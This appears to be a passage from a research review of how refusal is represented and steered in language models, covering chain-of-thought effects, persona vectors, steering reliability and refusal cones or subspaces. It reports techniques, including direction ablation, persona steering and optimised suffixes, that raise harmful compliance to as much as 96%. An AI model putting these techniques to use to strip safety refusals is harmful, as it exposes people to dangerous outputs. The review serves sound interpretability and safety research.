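In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four open models. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies for each chain, then scored every reply for compliance from 0 to 1. If one chain always led to a score of 0 and another always to 1, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5 overall but zero within each chain.

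Fixing the chain of thought substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. The prompt was the same each time, so differences between chains must have come from the text the model happened to write. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) often settled on refusal or compliance in its first sentence of reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually. Both observations come from 32 prompts per model, chosen because the reasoning made an unusually large difference.

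Ablating a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the activations from that of the text. They used the distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama 8B and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which it normally refused. They steered it away from refusal and either kept its original reasoning, removed it or let the model write new reasoning:

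| Source of the steering direction | Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original | 0% |
| End of the prompt | Original | 39% |
| End of the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| End of the prompt | Removed | 70% |
| End of the prompt | Regenerated during steering | 94% |
| No steering | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The 94% rate is hard to explain unless steering and reasoning interact. Steering while keeping the original reasoning reversed 39 refusals, and using reasoning from a steered run without further steering reversed 48. Even if the two groups had no requests in common, they would total only 87, so at least seven requests seem to have needed both changes. Steering appears to work partly by changing the model's written reasoning, which then makes compliance more likely.

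The comparison between 39% and 70% is weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning counteracts steering, but they don't report how often the model complies when they remove the reasoning without steering. If it answers some of the requests in that condition, part of the 31-point increase comes from the removal alone. The classifier matched human labels on only 86% of 50 responses, which is good enough to distinguish 39% from 94%, but not to conclude much from the difference between 39% and 43%.

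### Persona and the order of influence

A model's persona can also affect whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) built a "compliant persona" direction for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They paired 15 questions with eight instructions to be compliant and eight instructions to be the opposite, and kept about 200 coherent responses of each kind that followed the instructions. The persona direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token before the response. They computed the refusal direction in the usual way, as the difference between mean activations on 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca prompts.

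The persona vector and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so they are only weakly opposed. They may still be related in meaning, because the questions used to build the persona included requests for facts without warnings or caveats.

Zhong and Li added the persona vector at layer 20 and tested both models on 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal, either by adding the refusal direction or by removing the persona component, which they call a knockout. These are the results for Llama:

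| Intervention | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Persona, plus refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Persona, plus refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Persona, plus persona knockout at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Persona, plus persona knockout at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona, plus persona knockout at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Persona, plus persona knockout at layer 24 | 49.8% |
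| Persona, plus random knockout at layer 22 | 1.6% |

They conclude that the model first computes a refusal signal, and the persona then controls in later layers whether that signal affects the reply. In Qwen, the persona similarly lowered the refusal rate from 69.0% to 31.9%, and a knockout at layer 20 brought it back to 67.1%.

The experiment shows that the persona vector can suppress refusal, but the apparent order follows largely from where Zhong and Li added the vectors. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along the persona direction and steering adds 30. A knockout at the same layer changes 31 to 0, which nearly restores the unsteered model. A knockout at layer 18 can't remove the steering because it happens before the steering is added. The refusal vector added at layer 14 also comes before the persona vector, while the refusal vector added at layers 22 and 24 comes after it.

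The knockouts at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Refusal recovers less the longer the persona vector stays in place, which suggests that the layers just after 20 turn the vector into compliance. Like the random ablation in Leung's test, the random knockout is a weak control because it removes almost nothing.

When the model stopped refusing, it did not always comply with the harmful request. With the persona vector alone, Zhong and Li classed 42.2% of Llama's responses as bypassing refusal and 56.2% as degenerate, which includes incoherent text. When they also added refusal at layer 14, Llama Guard 3 classified 98.1% of responses as unsafe, but a classifier trained to score harmful answers gave an attack success rate of 0.8%. The claim that adding refusal early can worsen harmful compliance therefore depends heavily on which classifier is more accurate.

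Personas set by the prompt would better test the natural order, because the model would process them from the first layer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined such role-play prompts and found that strengthening refusal while suppressing a persona direction stopped more attacks than either change alone.

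## Why a fixed vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Most steering results so far are rates over a set of prompts. If a vector raises the refusal rate from 20% to 60%, the model still answers 40% of the prompts, and it may have refused some of those before steering. To find out why a vector works on some prompts and not others, researchers have to measure its effect on each prompt separately.

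### What averaging loses

Suppose a researcher gives a model four questions and records its activations on two answers to each, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't. Subtracting one activation from the other gives four differences. Their average, (0.5, 0.25), is the steering vector.

| Difference | Cosine similarity to the steering vector |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.89 |
| (2, 1) | 1.00 |
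| (−1, 2) | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | −0.80 |

If each difference is the change required for its question, the vector helps on the questions with differences (2, 0) and (2, 1). It doesn't help on the question with (−1, 2), and it pushes the activation for the question with (−1, −2) in the wrong direction.

The vector is also short because opposing components cancel. Its length is only 0.56, while the differences have an average length of 2.18. Multiplying the vector by four gives (2, 1), which is exactly right for one question, but also pushes the question whose difference is (−1, −2) four times as far in the wrong direction.

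The refusal direction is also a difference in mean activations, in this case between harmful and harmless prompts. But these prompts don't come in natural pairs, so there are no individual differences to inspect, and it is harder to tell whether the direction varies across prompts.

### How often steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of how steering varies between individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes, such as whether it would accept a change to its goals. For each dataset, they computed a vector from paired answers and added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they took the model's logit for the desired answer (its raw score before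 conversion to a probability) and subtracted the logit for the other answer. A line fitted to the seven results slopes upwards if steering works and downwards if it backfires.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, nearly half of the questions had negative slopes, meaning that the steering vector pushed their answers the wrong way. A random vector would probably also push about half of the answers the wrong way, so the vectors for those datasets were hardly better than chance at moving an individual answer in the right direction.

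Some of the failures came from the letters used to label the answers. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the desired answer was A or B so that the vector would not simply favour one letter. Steering still worked better for one letter than the other in many datasets, and the favoured letter varied between them. A vector that only favoured B would help when B was the desired answer and backfire when A was, so it would fail on half the inputs. Labels explained much of the variation in steering's effect in some datasets, but most of it was unexplained in others.

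The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, though two models are a small sample.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They computed vectors for 36 of these datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat using seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Every type had a positive average effect, and no type was clearly best. Depending on the type, the vectors had the opposite of their intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

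Many of these failures would matter little in practice, because the count includes any fall in the logit difference. If the model has only two choices, for example, a fall from 5 to 4.5 lowers the probability of the desired answer from 99.3% to 98.9%. Picking a letter is a very different task from writing a refusal, so the failure rates may not carry over to refusal steering.

### What predicts success

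Braun and colleagues identified two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. Braun examined both further in a thesis posted in February 2026. One property is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. In the example with four questions, agreement is 0.27.

The other is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the line between their means. The discriminability index measures this:

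d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the two groups' positions along the line, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. If the groups form bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about 2% of activations when d′ is 4 and 31% when d′ is 1.

Both properties had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. In the most steerable datasets, individual difference vectors were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable they were more than four times as long. When the difference vectors have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is roughly the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the best datasets and less than 0.25 for the worst. Even in the best datasets, then, a typical difference vector was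 about 60° away from the steering vector.

Agreement between the differences is less useful for comparing types of prompt. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the vectors did not steer more reliably. The shared instruction may produce a similar difference for every question, which would raise agreement without making the vector match the behaviour better.

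Braun also found that trained linear classifiers could separate the two groups even in datasets where they overlapped along the line between the means. This is only weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and measured separation on the same activations. With so many coordinates, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if the labels are random.

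Refusal of plainly harmful requests should be fairly easy to steer, judging by the separation measure. Llorente-Saguer reports an average AUROC of 0.975 for the difference of means, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.8 for normal distributions with equal variance. Over-refusal in Llama should be harder to steer because its direction varies between tasks.

Averaging may not be the only cause of failure. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, describes a cylinder around each input's activation, with a concept's main direction of change as its axis. In the plane perpendicular to the axis, a push brings out the concept faster in some sectors than in others. Gao reports this pattern for 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. The sensitive sectors can't be identified from the axis, so a vector with the right axis could still work on one input and fail on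 another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the full paper, concludes that this geometry, and not only imperfect vectors, causes the variability.

Pushing harder in the perpendicular plane made the target concept appear sooner, but it also made the text break down sooner. The effect of perpendicular pushes is consistent with the finding that even random vectors can raise harmful compliance. The sensitive sectors might be predictable from the activation itself even if they are not predictable from the axis, which is one reason to try methods that choose a vector for each input.

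### The same strength can be too weak or too strong

A vector can also fail on some inputs when its direction is right for all of them. Suppose that each unit of steering strength adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing, and that the log-odds start at −4 for prompt A and −8 for prompt B:

| Strength | Chance of refusing prompt A | Chance of refusing prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
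| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

At a strength of 3, steering usually works on prompt A and usually fails on prompt B, only because B started further from refusal.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived a similar S-shaped curve for a simplified language model. Their model gives each context a freely chosen vector and converts it to logits with a single matrix. They assume training has fitted the data perfectly and every token belongs to exactly one concept. As steering strength increases, the target concept becomes more likely, but the probability of most of its tokens peaks and then declines as probability concentrates on a few tokens. The peak comes at a different strength in each context, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

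The analysis also explains why weak steering does so little harm. A perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its prediction error, so a small step in any direction barely increases that error. When steering is weak, the added error grows with the square of the steering strength, so halving the strength cuts the added error to about a quarter.

When the steering vector is very strong, the prompt has little influence on the output. The activations (0, 3) and (4, 3) point in directions 53° apart. Adding 100 times (3, 4) gives (300, 403) and (304, 403), which are less than half a degree apart. Transformers rescale activations before using them, so these two would have nearly the same effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output of a standard transformer stops depending on the prompt as the strength grows without limit.

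Tests of the predictions covered eleven language models and concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. Prediction error rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, as expected, and the frequency of the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions included cases where steering made punctuation the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

### Changing the angle and the length

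Adding a vector changes an activation's direction and length by amounts that depend on the starting point. In the first section's example, the steering vector (3, 4) moves (0, 3) to (3, 7), which turns the activation by 23° and makes it about 2.5 times as long. The same vector moves (4, 3) to (7, 7), which turns it by only 8° and roughly doubles its length.

Rotation methods such as Angular Steering and Spherical Steering turn the activation and keep its length fixed. One version gives every activation the same cosine similarity γ to a direction r of length one:

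h′ = ‖h‖(γr + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation h, and u is the unit vector along what remains of h after ablating r. Another version rotates every activation by the same angle, so activations that start in different directions still end in different directions.

These methods assume that an activation's direction carries the concept and that changing its length is harmful. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested both assumptions on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers did almost as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals, while classifiers given only the length were close to chance, so the assumption about direction holds well for these concepts.

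Preserving an activation's length can make steering more harmful. Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation, which preserves length, with a form of addition that gives each activation just enough of the vector to reach the same cosine. The two methods produce activations with the same direction but different lengths. Under strong steering, rotation did much more damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text and to its accuracy on knowledge questions.

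They then rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 and made them 20% longer. This lowered perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8 compared with keeping the length fixed. Scores on the target concepts changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. The 20% increase was the largest they tried, so the best length may be greater.

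Geometry accounts for part of the difference. If an activation starts perpendicular to r, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks its original content to 71% of its size. Reaching the same cosine by addition preserves all of that content and makes the activation 40% longer. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the extra length gives the model more capacity to represent the context.

The explanation can't be quite that simple, because rescaling gives the next layer the same input from two activations that differ only in length. Length matters afterwards, when the layer adds its output to the activation. The same output changes a longer activation proportionally less, which may protect it from outputs the layer computed from an unusual input.

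In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, restoring the activation's original length after adding the vector made little difference, and two methods that preserved length behaved differently from each other. Rotation therefore isn't a general fix for unreliable steering. They also did not test refusal, so the best combination of angle and length for it remains unknown.

### Activations that no prompt produces

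An ordinary prompt also changes a model's activations, so one might expect some other prompt to have the same effect as a steering vector. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under certain assumptions, there is almost never an exact match. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so their activations can't fill a continuous space. The proof shows that steering almost never lands on one of the points they do reach:

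1. Take two prompts, and let g be the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the ordinary activation of the other. They match only if g is zero.
2. Treat g as a function of the model's parameters. If the model uses smooth functions of a suitable kind, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point.
3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
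4. Mishra and colleagues construct parameters for which g isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility.
5. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore have zero probability of producing a match. Earlier work by other researchers had shown that a finite amount of training preserves this kind of property.

The proof covers random steering vectors and differences of means that use at least two prompts of each kind. The result would be false with only one prompt of each kind, because adding the difference to one prompt's activation would give exactly the other prompt's activation. Someone could also design a vector to produce a match at one token, but the activations would almost certainly differ at the next token.

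The theorem concerns exact equality between real numbers. The proof doesn't cover the rounding that computers do, though Mishra and colleagues also found no matches in a model with heavily rounded weights. More importantly, a steered activation could be extremely close to an ordinary one without matching it. The theorem applies even to a steering vector far too small to change any output, so it doesn't show that steering makes activations unnatural enough to matter.

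Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. On steered activations, it failed to find a match at the first token, and even the closest candidates were far away. When they instead chose the closest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the model's unsteered response. In these tests, steering moved the activation away from the one its own prompt produces without moving it close to any other token's activation.

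Two different activations can still lead to the same words. Some prompts that stopped a model from refusing produced activations that were further from the steered ones than those of the original prompt. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same behaviour, but the theorem doesn't rule that out. Mishra and colleagues recommend testing the risks from steering and from prompting separately, since most users of closed models can change only the text.

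### Basins of refusal and compliance

Steered models usually keep writing sensible text, which is surprising if steering produces activations that no prompt would. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that later layers partly correct such disturbances. The paper describes a basin as a region where the layers pull nearby activations closer together relative to the surrounding space.

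To find basins, they took an activation and moved it around a circle centred on zero, which kept its length fixed. They passed the points on the circle through several layers and measured how quickly the output changed with the angle. Slow change indicates a basin, and fast change indicates a boundary between basins.

In three base models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, pairs of activations from real text usually had a boundary between them. Pairs of artificial activations with similar overall statistics usually shared one basin. The height of the boundary distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. This is good evidence that the layers respond differently to real activations, and that matching their mean and spread isn't enough to imitate them.

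Finlayson and colleagues then mapped activations along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, at each token of a normal answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and of a refusal of a harmful request. Activations for the answer lay in one basin, and those for the refusal lay in another, further along the refusal direction. When they steered the activation at only the first token of the reply to the harmless question into the refusal basin, the model refused. Activations at later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin without further steering.

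This fits Arditi's suggestion that refusal is binary, but the evidence is a few example requests, and the second basin was often shallow. The later tokens may also have been in the refusal basin simply because the model was continuing a refusal it had begun.

The main quantitative test concerned language. Finlayson and colleagues steered a Llama model from English to Chinese and adjusted the strength for each activation so that it landed in the middle of the next basin. The table shows how often the most likely next token was still not Chinese, excluding tokens such as punctuation that belong to no particular language:

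| Steering strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Set by the basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each activation | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Using the basins improved on the tuned strength by 0.6 points on Wikipedia and 1.6 points on other text. These gains are about 9% and 37%, respectively, of the improvement available from choosing the best strength each time. The basins therefore contain useful information about strength, especially for unfamiliar text, but the middle of a basin often isn't the best target.

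Basins would explain why steering can have a threshold. Later layers would largely undo a small push, while a push across the boundary would move the activation into a region that leads to refusal. A much larger push might overshoot that region, which could explain why stronger steering sometimes works less well. Inputs that start at different distances from the boundary would need pushes of different sizes.

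But a threshold alone isn't evidence of basins. Prompts A and B had thresholds at strengths of 2 and 4 in an example without basins, because converting log-odds to probability produces an S-shaped curve. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by plotting the log-odds of refusing against strength for one prompt at a time. Without basins, the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts a straight line for the log-odds between any two tokens. With basins, the plot would show a nearly flat stretch, a steep rise at the boundary and another flat stretch. Averaging refusal rates over many prompts could hide these steps, because sharp thresholds at different strengths average out to a smooth curve.

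## Refusal as a subspace or a cone: how many dimensions it takes

Choosing a better steering strength for each prompt won't help if refusal depends on more than one direction. Researchers disagree about whether it does, in large part because they count different things. Some have found cones or subspaces of refusal directions, while others have found that one direction controls refusal almost completely, sometimes in models from the same families.

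### Subspaces and cones

A steering subspace contains every vector made by multiplying each of a set of steering directions by any number, positive or negative, and adding the results. A concept cone allows no negative multiples, and every direction in it must produce the same behaviour.

Two steering directions can be drawn as east and north on a map. Their subspace is then the whole map, and their cone is the quarter between east and north, including the two edges. If east and north both push a model towards refusal, north-east should too. South-west is in the subspace but should push the model away from refusal, and south-east may do nothing because the effects of its southward and eastward parts cancel.

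The distinction between a subspace and a cone matters most when steering adds a vector, because ablation treats opposite directions alike. Ablating south-west is the same as ablating north-east, since both lie on one line. Ablating the two-dimensional subspace removes both coordinates, while ablating one direction from the cone leaves the component perpendicular to it.

### What a refusal direction has to do

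*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) defines a refusal direction by its effects. Adding more of it should make the model steadily more likely to refuse. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests it normally refuses, without changing its responses to harmless ones.

A difference of means may meet these conditions, but it is not calculated to do so. Wollschläger and colleagues turned each condition into a penalty and adjusted a random vector in small steps to reduce the total penalty. The resulting directions had fewer side effects. Across seven models, ablating the difference of means lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the optimised direction.

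On XSTest, models steered with the optimised directions also refused more harmful requests at any given rate of over-refusal than models steered with the difference of means. Some of the over-refusal in other steering experiments may therefore come from an imprecise vector, though a better vector didn't eliminate the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

The search partly depended on the older method, because its target responses came from the same models steered along the difference-of-means direction. It therefore favored vectors that imitated that direction's effects. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target responses for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

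### Cones of up to five dimensions

To find a cone, they replaced the single vector with several perpendicular ones, which form the cone's edges. At each step they scored the edges and a sample of directions between them, adjusted the edges to improve the scores, and made them perpendicular again.

With this method, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by ablating 256 directions drawn from it, one at a time. The worst directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, so saying that every direction in a five-dimensional cone controls refusal somewhat overstates the result. In Qwen2.5, performance fell fastest in the smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since the residual stream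 has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter version and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

A cone can exist even when refusal depends on a single number. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of an activation's two coordinates is above 7. A benign request is at (0, 0) and a harmful one is at (6, 6). Steering either adds a vector of length 8 to the benign activation or ablates a direction from the harmful one:

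| Direction | Benign request after addition | Harmful request after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| East | (8, 0), sum 8: refused | (0, 6), sum 6: answered |
| North-east | (5.7, 5.7), sum 11.3: refused | (0, 0), sum 0: answered |
| North | (0, 8), sum 8: refused | (6, 0), sum 6: answered |
| South-east | (5.7, −5.7), sum 0: answered | (6, 6), sum 12: refused |

Every direction from east to north passes both tests, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. But the model uses only the sum of the east and north coordinates, which measures how far north-east the activation is. East and north pass the tests because each is only 45° from north-east.

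This explanation also predicts that larger cones will have weaker edges, because several perpendicular edges can't all be close to the one direction that matters. When N edges are equally close to it, each has a cosine of 1/√N with it, which is 0.71 for two edges and 0.45 for five. The decline that Wollschläger and colleagues observed is therefore as consistent with a single underlying direction as with several mechanisms. A single direction doesn't by itself explain why larger models support larger cones.

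They also tested whether different directions work on different prompts. For each harmful prompt, they tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone in Gemma-2-2B and kept the most effective. With few attempts, this worked better than sampling the same number of responses with one direction, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts. The directions seem to complement one another, but this can also happen when refusal depends only on the sum. For a request at (9, 3), ablating east leaves a sum of 3 and the model answers, while ablating north leaves 9 and it still refuses.

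### Perpendicular directions can still interact

If two directions are perpendicular, ablating one doesn't change an activation's component along the other at that layer, but it can change that component at later layers. Suppose an activation has components (3, 1) along the two directions, and a later layer adds twice the first component to the second. Without ablation, the layer outputs (3, 7). If the first component has been ablated, the layer receives and outputs (0, 1), so the second component ends at 1 instead of 7.

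Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference of means. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer during a normal run, and let x₋μ be the activation at the same layer when the model runs with direction μ ablated. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

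cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

Two directions are independent in this sense if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations. Wollschläger and colleagues searched again with a penalty for breaking this condition and found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference-of-means direction and of one another. Each produced clearly more compliance with harmful requests than a random vector did, though the later ones were less effective.

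In Gemma-2-2B, harmful compliance rose as more of these directions were ablated together. Ablating four or more produced more harmful compliance than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers produced no such gain. This is good evidence that the difference of means misses part of what controls refusal in that model.

It is weaker evidence for separate refusal mechanisms, because the condition covers how strongly each direction appears, not how the model uses it. In the example with the sum, ablating either the east or north direction leaves the other's coordinate unchanged. If the activation also had large components in other directions, so that ablation hardly changed its length, the two directions would come very close to meeting the condition even though both affect refusal only through their sum.

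Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether text could change activations along one of the independent directions. They optimised suffixes for harmful prompts to suppress the direction, and the model answered 36% of the prompts, about as many as when they ablated it. Text input alone can therefore change activations along this direction. But they also optimised the suffixes to make the model agree, so suppressing the direction may not have caused all of the compliance.

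### Smaller directions that feed a dominant one

Another way to look for several dimensions is to compare a model before and after safety training. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse a range of jailbreaks. They then fitted a formula that predicts each activation after training from the activation before it:

x_after ≈ W x_before + b

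If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. A singular value decomposition of W − I gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much training changed the model's response to them. Pan and colleagues counted how many of these directions were needed to account for a chosen share of the total change, measured by squared size. If three directions had sizes of 4, 2 and 1, their squares would be 16, 4 and 1. The largest direction would account for 76% of the change and the largest two for 95%, so two directions would be needed to reach a 90% threshold.

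By this measure, the number of dimensions of refusal varied with the layer and the training method, even in one model with one set of jailbreaks. With ordinary fine-tuning, it was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it kept rising through the last layer.

In the later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal well. Removing it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned during the fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues traced the smaller directions back to the words that contributed most to them. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" and weakened the largest direction at layer 25. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and strengthened that layer-25 direction. Their influence scores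 were −0.11 and 0.09, compared with 0.52 for the largest direction at layer 14.

A third small direction was active when a prompt combined an imagined scenario with a cheerful promise to help. Removing it stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak but not the others. These results suggest that several features in the middle layers feed into one dominant direction in the later layers. A researcher who studied only those later layers could reasonably conclude that refusal is one-dimensional.

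Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the smaller directions at once, and the model refused less. But this moved activations along the dominant direction past where harmful prompts usually lie, farther from the benign ones, so unusual activations may have caused some of the drop in refusal. Their method also finds only what this training changed. Training on jailbreaks would be expected to produce features for jailbreak styles, and a feature that the model already had might not appear.

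### A faster search

Searching for a cone requires running the model forwards and backwards many times, which takes hours on a laptop with a high-end graphics card. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, describes a search that takes seconds once the activations are available. RFM stands for "recursive feature machine" and AGOP for "average gradient outer product".

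The method trains a classifier f to separate activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones, then finds the directions in which its output changes fastest. The gradient ∇f is the direction of fastest change at one activation. Averaging over n activations gives the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The main directions of M span the subspace. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so M would contain only one direction. If the boundary between harmful and harmless activations curves, the gradients vary and M contains more than one.

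Winninger compared this method with the difference of means and with a reimplementation of Wollschläger and colleagues' cone search. The table shows harmful compliance after ablating one direction or five:

| Model | No ablation | Difference of means | Cone search, 1 → 5 | RFM-AGOP, 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 67% → 72% | 77% → 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 76% → 79% | 73% → 94% |
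| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% → 56% | 52% → 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 23% → 34% | 20% → 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | not tested | 6% → 19% |

In Qwen3-8B, no method achieved more than 23% with one direction, while five RFM-AGOP directions achieved 73%. Winninger concludes that larger models need several dimensions. But Siu and colleagues got 89% harmful compliance from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B by ablating one direction, so size can't be the whole reason. Qwen3 models also reason before they answer, which may help them keep refusing under steering.

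The comparison between methods also has problems. Winninger trained the cones on English prompts with the models' reasoning switched off, but trained RFM-AGOP on closely matched pairs in four languages, so RFM-AGOP's better results could come partly from the data. Winninger also chose layers by how well the classifier separated the prompts. Good separation at a layer does not guarantee that ablation there affects refusal, which may explain the poor results in Qwen3-14B.

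Ablating up to ten random directions didn't change refusal in the two largest models, but this is a weak control, as it was in Leung's test. The results on a general knowledge test are more informative. Qwen3-8B kept its score after the ablations that made it comply, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain its compliance. Qwen3-14B's score fell, for reasons Winninger could not identify.

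The directions behave differently when added. In Qwen3-8B, adding the main direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second did so for some requests but soon made the model produce nonsense, and adding the other three had little or no effect. Most directions in the subspace therefore fail one of the tests that define a cone, although Winninger calls it a refusal cone. The directions that fail may carry information that helps sustain a refusal but isn't enough to start one.

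### The point where control stops improving

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures a behaviour's steering dimensionality, the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. Control should improve as the subspace grows to that size and then level off, both when steering adds vectors from the subspace and when it ablates the subspace. For example, if subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions succeeded on 60%, 80%, 95% and 95% of prompts under both interventions, the steering dimensionality would be 3. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended change.

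They tested subspaces of those four sizes in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two kinds of refusal. The first was refusal of harmful requests, which models learn in safety training. The second was refusal on instruction, where the prompt tells the model to refuse everything and a user asks, for example, about nuclear fission and fusion.

For refusal from safety training, a single direction was enough in both models to induce refusal of harmless requests and suppress refusal of harmful ones. More dimensions added little, and in Qwen, ablating three or five began to make responses incoherent.

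More than one direction could steer refusal. Wang and colleagues extracted directions by clustering the differences between harmful and harmless activations, by principal component analysis, and by singular value decomposition. All three methods worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis did not work in Llama, perhaps because it first subtracts the average difference.

Even with five dimensions, ablation did not suppress instructed refusal while keeping responses coherent. In Llama, control by addition largely levelled off at three dimensions with the clustering method, but ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but made many responses incoherent. The subspaces built from harmful and harmless prompts also did little to suppress instructed refusal.

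One successful direction is enough to prove that one dimension can control a behaviour, but a few unsuccessful five-dimensional subspaces don't prove that all of them would fail. The extraction methods may have missed one that works.

### Two contrasts built differently

The extraction is a particular concern because Wang and colleagues built the two kinds of subspace from different data. For safety refusal, they compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts. For instructed refusal, they took harmless questions, attached a refusal or an answer to each, and compared activations at the end of the response.

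By the end of a response, the model has already refused or complied. Its activation at that point may reflect the topic of the last sentence, or the fact that the text is ending, more than whatever caused the refusal. A subspace built from these activations could capture the style of refusal text but miss what causes the model to refuse.

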